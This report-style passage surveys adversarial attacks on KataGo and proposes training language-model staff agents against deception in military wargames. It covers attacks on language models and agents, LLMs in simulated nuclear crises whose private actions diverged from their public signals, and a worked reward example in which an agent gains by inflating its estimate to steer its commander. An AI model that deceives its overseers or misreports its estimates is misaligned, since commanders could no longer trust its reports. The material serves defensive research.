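The fifth and sixth rows show the same attacker, which had not faced any of the intermediate versions of KataGo and was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It easily beat the final version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, which is already enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined 4,096, the attacker almost always lost, and further training did not help. The repeated rounds therefore made KataGo harder to beat, provided it examined enough positions per move. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when KataGo examined many more positions than that, so examining more positions was not a reliable defence.

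All the attackers from the nine rounds used rings. They differed mainly in the stones inside the ring, but also in its size and position. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn each one almost from scratch. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of games (at 512 positions per move) to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that meets only opponents that reason as it does may never discover what it misjudges.

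Another design has done better against the original attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers. They had the original attacker play on from 24 positions that already contained rings. The attacker won 70.4% of games against an ordinary convolutional network and 23.9% against the combined network. They did not train a new attacker against the combined network, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed attack is easier to withstand than a new one. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a Go program that withstands new attackers.

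### Why a strong player can be easy to exploit

Self-play mainly improves a program's average result against the opponents it meets in training. Exploitability depends on the worst result against any opponent. If *w*(*o*) is the program's win rate against opponent *o*, and *p*(*o*) is how often it meets that opponent in training, the two quantities are

$$\text{average}=\sum_{o}p(o)\,w(o)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{worst case}=\min_{o}\,w(o)$$

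Suppose a ring decides one self-play game in 10,000, and KataGo always loses those games. Fixing this mistake would raise its average win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so training provides almost no signal to correct it. But an attacker that can create a ring in every game can use the mistake to win almost every time.

Adversarial training adds a few attackers to the opponents a program is trained to beat on average. The program learns to beat those attackers, but it may still lose to one that uses a slightly different ring of stones. In theory, ideal self-play ends at a Nash equilibrium, where no such weakness remains, but real training may stop short of it, as Self-RedTeam's did.

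Ataraxos has been tested much less than KataGo, so these results don't show that self-play works in games of bluffing and fails in games like Go. KataGo had been public for three years, and many professionals had used it, before Wang and colleagues' attack. Ataraxos has faced one determined expert for 20 games of full Stratego, and nobody appears to have trained a program specifically to beat it. It may well be harder to exploit, because it plays unpredictably and its training preserved a variety of strategies. An attacker trained for thousands of processor-days, as in Go, would be a much better test than another champion.

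Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways to train against more of the possible opponents. One is to find new attacks using less computing power, since finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them in their nine rounds. The other is to use methods built around equilibrium, such as DeepNash's, or a population of opponents that grows as training finds new best responses.

Results from smaller games give some reason to doubt that the choice of training method will be enough. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Over more than 7,000 training runs, three families of specialised methods, including one based on adding best responses, did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. But Go is far too large for that calculation,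 and a population of agents might still help there by exposing weaknesses that self-play rarely reaches.

### What should carry over to language-model agents

The most useful lesson for testing a staff agent is that steady progress against past attackers does not show it could resist a new one. KataGo kept beating all its earlier attackers through nine rounds and still lost to a new one that took little compute to train. An army should therefore ask a team that took no part in the training to build an attacker against the finished agent, starting from a different model.

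Language models show a similar pattern when the kind of attack changes. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a model trained against a learning attacker that wrote readable prompts. Training reduced the success rates of two adaptive attack methods that also write readable prompts from 45.0% and 48.8% to 7.2% and 10.0%. It helped less against a third method, which searches for strings of characters that need not be readable. That method's success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%.

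KataGo's rule about passing stopped every attack of one kind, while training against ring attacks left other ring attacks available. *AutoDojo* (2026) similarly reports the strongest protection from systems that restrict where an agent may get the details of an action, such as the address for an email, rather than look for malicious text. But a rule protects only what it covers, and KataGo's rule led researchers to discover the ring attack.

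Attackers may also target the defence itself. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), language-model agents wrote attacks on robots' software and defences against those attacks over eight rounds. In the fifth and sixth rounds, the attacking agents began to target the new defence. Similarly, if a staff agent confirms suspicious messages by phone, the enemy has a reason to change the phone number on file.

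The calculation for the hill is harder to apply because a staff agent rarely knows the exact value of each outcome, and the enemy can invent moves that the calculation leaves out. The principle may still help an army that can verify only some reports. Choosing some of them at random prevents the enemy from learning which lies will go unchecked, though the most dangerous reports should still have a higher chance of being checked.

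Go is in some ways an easier case than staff work. Each turn allows a limited set of legal moves, and a Go program does not have to give up ordinary strength to become robust, whereas a language model can become safer by refusing useful work. But someone can explain a new attack to a language model in words, which they can't do with KataGo. The explanation could protect an agent within minutes of the attack's discovery, if the agent can apply it to variants without becoming suspicious of honest reports.

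An enemy may also have less access than KataGo's attackers, who could practise against a frozen copy for as long as they liked. An army could guard its staff agent closely and update it between operations. Tseng and colleagues also suggest defences that keep learning while an attacker searches for a weakness. Secrecy would not fully protect the agent, though, because an attack practised on one program can work on another. Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The human expert also beat Leela Zero with the ring attack.

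## Wargames as a training ground for staff agents

Under the CSIS proposal, staff agents would learn through repeated games. In a military wargame, players make decisions for a friendly "blue" side and an enemy "red" side, and umpires or a computer work out the results. Red's plan is recorded, so a trainer can check afterwards which reports were false and what red wanted. To train staff agents, the games would also need a red player that deceives well, a reasonably realistic simulation, and enough repetitions for the agents to learn from.

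### ChatGPT plays Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. According to Wolfe (2026) in *Playing the Adversary*, the aim was to test the AI, not the officers. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. Over five turns, the officers tried to agree on NATO's response, and ChatGPT produced one combined Russian decision at a time. Its prompt gave weights to Russian institutions and penalised escalation. A gamemaster checked its output only for obvious errors.

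When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also declared a "Scientific Safety Zone", citing a 1974 treaty on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty allows no such zones, but the claim was plausible enough that the allies debated how to answer it in public.

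A trainer would want lies like the treaty claim, which can be checked but still do damage, though that claim may have been an ordinary factual error. ChatGPT also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. A staff agent trained against this opponent might learn to catch lies by their careless mistakes, which a competent enemy would avoid.

The officers and four outside specialists on Russia found the mix of pressure and deniability realistic, but they thought ChatGPT was too calm. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything out of proportion, and some players felt that it applied pressure whatever NATO did. Its methods were consistent, but its goal was less clear. At one point it proposed an Arctic environmental conference that served no obvious Russian purpose. Wolfe suggests fixing a goal at the start of each game and showing it to the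 gamemaster. That would also help a trainer, because the software could then compare a staff agent's estimate of red's intent with the recorded goal.

This was a single game with no human red team for comparison. It shows that a general-purpose model can keep experienced officers busy for five turns, but it doesn't show that the model's moves predict what Russia would do.

### Signals and actions in simulated nuclear crises

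Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, measured deception more directly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Payne scored every option on a ladder from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only written descriptions, not the scores.

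Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low stakes, but once a crisis turned nuclear, 60% to 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. An opponent that judged Claude by its early turns would therefore have trusted its signals after they became unreliable.

In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the last of them, it signalled an escalation step rated 350 but took one rated 80. On the next turn it signalled a nuclear campaign rated 725 and carried it out. A random accident built into the game then turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through, and forecast a conventional attack. Egypt's repeated mobilisations before 1973 similarly led Israel to discount the threat of an attack.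 Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation, though it may have changed course because the deadline was near. In either case its last signal was true, so a detector that checked that message for a lie would not have found one.

In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's false alarms might hide a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. The models' forecasts were fairly good in games without a deadline, with average errors of 85 points on the ladder for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. The worst failures came when a deadline changed how the opponent behaved. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

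These games are closer to what the CSIS proposal needs than most of the experiments so far, because each model remembered its opponent's recent behaviour and worst betrayals. But the memory lasted only one game, and nobody trained the models on the results. An agent trained on such games should face some opponents that become more dangerous near a deadline and others that stay the same, or it will learn to expect only one kind.

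### How officers use an agent's advice

A staff agent can also do harm through the people who rely on it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), the Military Strategy Magazine article that expressed doubts about staff agents, gives an example from a July 2025 game at the Army War College. A team asked Donovan, the Scale AI platform that the CSIS researchers used, for a plan, and the one it produced ignored resource limits. The players noticed this thirty minutes into the game, but one still objected that "the machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

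Nobody was trying to deceive Donovan, but an enemy who got a false report into an agent's first draft could benefit from the same reluctance to abandon it. A training game should therefore also measure what the officers decide after reading the agent's advice.

In another exercise that month, about a Chinese cyberattack, neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by design, come up with a possibility that nothing in its data suggests. That is too much to infer from one exercise with GPT-4o, especially as the students missed Taiwan too, and Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. They are more convincing when they warn that repeated self-play will teach the wrong lessons if the simulation starts from bad data.

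### An army board game with a feint

*Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) describes ARL Battlespace, a game about deception that the Army Research Laboratory built to develop AI that helps commanders make decisions. The game resembles chess, with one board for land and another for air, but each unit sees only the squares immediately around it. Players on the same team share what they see and plan together.

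In one of its scenarios, which is much like the river, a wall with two gaps separates the teams. Blue's soldiers fire missiles through the left gap so that red will expect an attack there, and blue's tanks then go through the right gap. To plan this, an agent has to predict what red will infer from the missiles, an ability the researchers call AI theory of mind. In a second version, blue also hacks red's network to create false tanks near the left gap, so that the real missiles and the false tanks both suggest an attack there. Hung and colleagues suspect that faking the missiles as well could backfire.

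The researchers did not test either scenario. In their only experiment with agents, which was much simpler, five people played 20 games in pairs against opponents that moved at random, and the researchers built agents that copied how often the people chose each action. The best of these agents won 89.4% of its games of capture the flag, also against random opponents. A feint cannot fool such opponents because they draw no conclusions from what they see. The two-gap scenario would still be an easy place to start, since its rules are simple and the software tracks every unit's true position.

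### What the Pentagon is building

Ender's Foundry, one of the Pentagon's seven flagship AI projects, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation. The Pentagon and its Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office use the same one-sentence description of the project, which mentions staying ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries" but not deception.

In November 2025 the Air Force asked companies for simulations that could run up to 10,000 times faster than real time. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it also wanted to use reinforcement learning to produce agents that imitate an adversary and play against people, teams and other agents. Under the Department of Defense request, every entity in the simulation would be an autonomous agent that reacts to events. Such a simulation would be very close to the training ground that staff agents would need, but this was a request for information, not a working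 system.

The U.S. Air Force has so far used a more modest system. Its *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes the first game played with WarMatrix, which links existing simulations, speeds up analysis and records decisions, while people still judge the results. More than 150 people took part over two weeks.

Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* argues that the military should do much more AI wargaming, which is now small and fragmented and has produced too little comparative evidence. The company has a commercial interest in the subject. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Scale AI's language models would be part of Thunderforge, a set of planning tools for American headquarters in the Pacific and Europe. But the paper's main proposal, to compare staffs with and without agents in every major wargame that uses AI, is a good one. To learn anything about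 deception, the organisers would also have to plant false reports and include a third group of staffs whose agents had trained against such reports.

### One training cycle, worked through

The following cycle is an illustration with invented numbers, set at the river from the earlier examples. Nobody appears to have published a training run like it.

A red agent has to get its forces across a river. It decides to cross in the north and stage a feint in the south, where a small force opens fire among inflatable decoy vehicles. It also plants two reports of bridging equipment on the southern road. The software stores the plan and marks which reports are planted before play begins.

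The blue staff agent reads these two reports along with forty others, most of them accurate and a few honestly mistaken. It then estimates the probability that the main crossing will be in the north and recommends where to put the reserve. Its first estimate is 70%. After the feint, it lowers the estimate to 20% and recommends putting the reserve in the south. Red crosses in the north unopposed, and the brigade takes a loss of 3.

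The game has now revealed the truth, so the software can score the estimate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a set of forecasts and what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability the agent assigned to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For this forecast, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the agent had stayed at 70%, the score would have been 0.09, and an agent that always answered 50% would get 0.25.

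The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real estimate. If the agent believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2\;=\;q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The reward could then combine the Brier score with the brigade's loss *L*:

$$R=-\frac{L}{3}-B$$

The table shows the reward for three final estimates, assuming that the agent positions the reserve to minimise the expected loss and that red crosses in the north.

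| Estimated chance of a northern crossing | Reserve | Loss | Brier score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | North | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 40% | North | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |
| 20% | South | 3 | 0.64 | −1.64 |

When the agent puts the chance of a northern crossing at 40%, the feint has misled it but not changed its recommendation. Given the river game's losses, the reserve should stay in the north unless that chance falls below 25%. A reward based only on the loss would be the same for the first two rows, so it would not teach the agent that it had nearly been fooled.

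However, combining the two scores can train the agent to mislead its own commander. Suppose the agent believes there is a 30% chance of a northern crossing, and the commander always sends the reserve to the likelier place. If the agent honestly reports 30%, the commander sends the reserve south, and the expected loss is 0.9. If it reports 51%, the commander sends the reserve north, and the expected loss is 0.7. The exaggeration adds about 0.067 to the reward through the smaller loss and subtracts only 0.044 through the worse Brier score. Doubling the weight of the Brier score would remove the incentive to exaggerate in this example. Teaching the commander to consider the agent's recommendation as well as its estimate would also help, because the agent could then argue for the north without inflating the estimate.

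The agent should also estimate how likely each report is to be planted. If 2% of reports are planted, an agent that answers 2% every time gets a Brier score of about 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0, without identifying a single lie. An agent's score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with this baseline.

To give red a reason to build trust, the trainer can link five days of play, let both agents remember them, and reward red for the result of the whole campaign. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an informant works for the enemy. A loyal informant is right 90% of the time. A double agent tells the truth for four days, always correctly, because the enemy knows its own plans, and lies on the fifth. After four correct reports, the chance that the informant is a double agent is

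$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.9^4}\approx 28\%$$

The perfect record has made the informant slightly more suspect. An agent that only counted correct reports would have trusted the informant more, as the enemy intended. A cleverer red agent would add a few harmless mistakes, so blue would need to train against that version too.

After the campaign, the software stores red's plan, and both agents retrain on their rewards. Later rounds mix new opponents with stored ones, as CoER does, and include many days with no deception. Some of the true reports should look suspicious, so that blue loses if it rejects them.

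Finally, human teams that took no part in the training play red. Half face the trained agent and half face an untrained copy, in the same scenarios. If training raised the share of correct recommendations from 60% to 75%, the trial would need about 150 games with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible with simple games. Marine Corps University runs an online wargaming tournament for up to 1,000 people in which each pair plays two games at once, with each player taking a different side in each game, in about three to four hours.

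### Learning the simulator instead of the enemy

Agents in this cycle would learn whatever the simulator rewards, even where the simulator is wrong. If one language model writes the planted reports and another writes the honest ones, the staff agent may learn to score well by telling the two writing styles apart, without comparing any report with the map. A trainer could check for this by having people rewrite both kinds of report and by testing the agent in a second simulator built by a different team. Field results from DARPA's SABER programme could eventually show how often real decoys fool real sensors, if the programme measures that.

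An agent can also learn to exploit a language model used as umpire. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, describes a game in which a model compared two sides' plans and recommended an outcome without any instructions on how to judge them. The model's own criteria were the balance between risk and decisiveness, coordination across land, sea, air and other domains, and relations with allies. These are sensible topics for a seminar, but an agent rewarded by such an umpire could learn to praise allies in every plan. The umpire for a training game should calculate outcomes, such as whether the reserve reaches a crossing in time, rather than judge how well a plan reads.

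### Red agents that do not think like the enemy

The two experiments with AI adversaries erred in opposite directions. Wolfe's Russia never made a nuclear threat, while at least one side made nuclear signals in every one of Payne's games. Payne's models never used any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The experiments used different models, but the prompts and scenarios probably account for much of the contrast, since Wolfe's prompt penalised escalation. Neither result is good evidence of how a particular government would behave.

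*How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports on a talk by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis. Niewood plans to use the same AI tools for red as for blue, but warned that "adversaries may think differently than we do". The retired general David Deptula noted that China has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe. This leaves little evidence for checking whether a simulated Chinese commander is realistic.

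Niewood hopes that AI "personas" of commanders will help, and Wolfe recommends adding a leader's temperament and fear of humiliation to the prompt. That may make red more varied, but it could also train the staff agent on a stereotype. It seems safer to train against many kinds of red agent, some cautious, some reckless and some badly informed, and to hold a few kinds back for testing. The staff agent would then have to work out from red's actions which kind it faced.

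### Few realistic games and many secrets

The first WarMatrix game took two weeks to get through just over six moves, each representing 24 hours. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk's *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* describes an even larger effort at the Naval War College, Global 21, which had more than 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. The new AI and simulation tools required more staff, computers and space. AI tools can also have difficulty identifying which of the players' decisions mattered, which a trainer would need to know to reward the right ones.

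At the Air Force's target speed, the simulator would run a 24-hour move in less than nine seconds, so the language models would take up most of the playing time. If each side took a minute to decide on each move, a six-move game would last about seven minutes, and one copy of the simulator could play roughly 200 games a day. Running many copies at once could supply enough games for training. Games with capable people would still be scarce, so an army should save them for testing.

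Secrecy reduces that number further. Marine Corps University's players log in from personal computers outside the service's network, so their games cannot include real war plans. Games that do include them are limited to people with the right clearance, who may already know how the agent was trained. An agent trained on secret plans might also reveal them in its answers. Scale AI proposes shared facilities at both classified and unclassified levels. These could be used to train agents on invented countries and unclassified equipment, then run a few classified tests to see whether the skill carries over. Nobody knows whether it would, and the same is true of skills learned in Among Us.

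### An enemy who studies the agent

A real enemy would also look for the trained agent's habits. If the agent always asks for a second drone flight before moving the reserve, the enemy can jam the drones or use the delay to cross.

A Marine Corps tournament called Mindgame could show how quickly people find such habits. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that it was due to run from December 1, 2026, to April 1, 2027. Players face an AI opponent from the company Strategy Robot that uses game theory and adapts during play. The AI commands forces in battles between carrier groups and against drone swarms, so the tournament will not test how a staff agent reads reports.

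The contest's rules are well suited to finding the AI's weaknesses, though. According to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps' New 'Fight Club' Pits Humans Against AI* (2026), people can play the AI many times, and only their five best scores in each scenario count. A player can lose a dozen games while experimenting and still finish first by finding a trick that works five times. An army could run a similar contest against its staff agent, with people planting the reports, and give one team a copy of the agent to practise on for a month. Comparing each team's first game with its twentieth would show how much protection the agent loses once an enemy has studied it.
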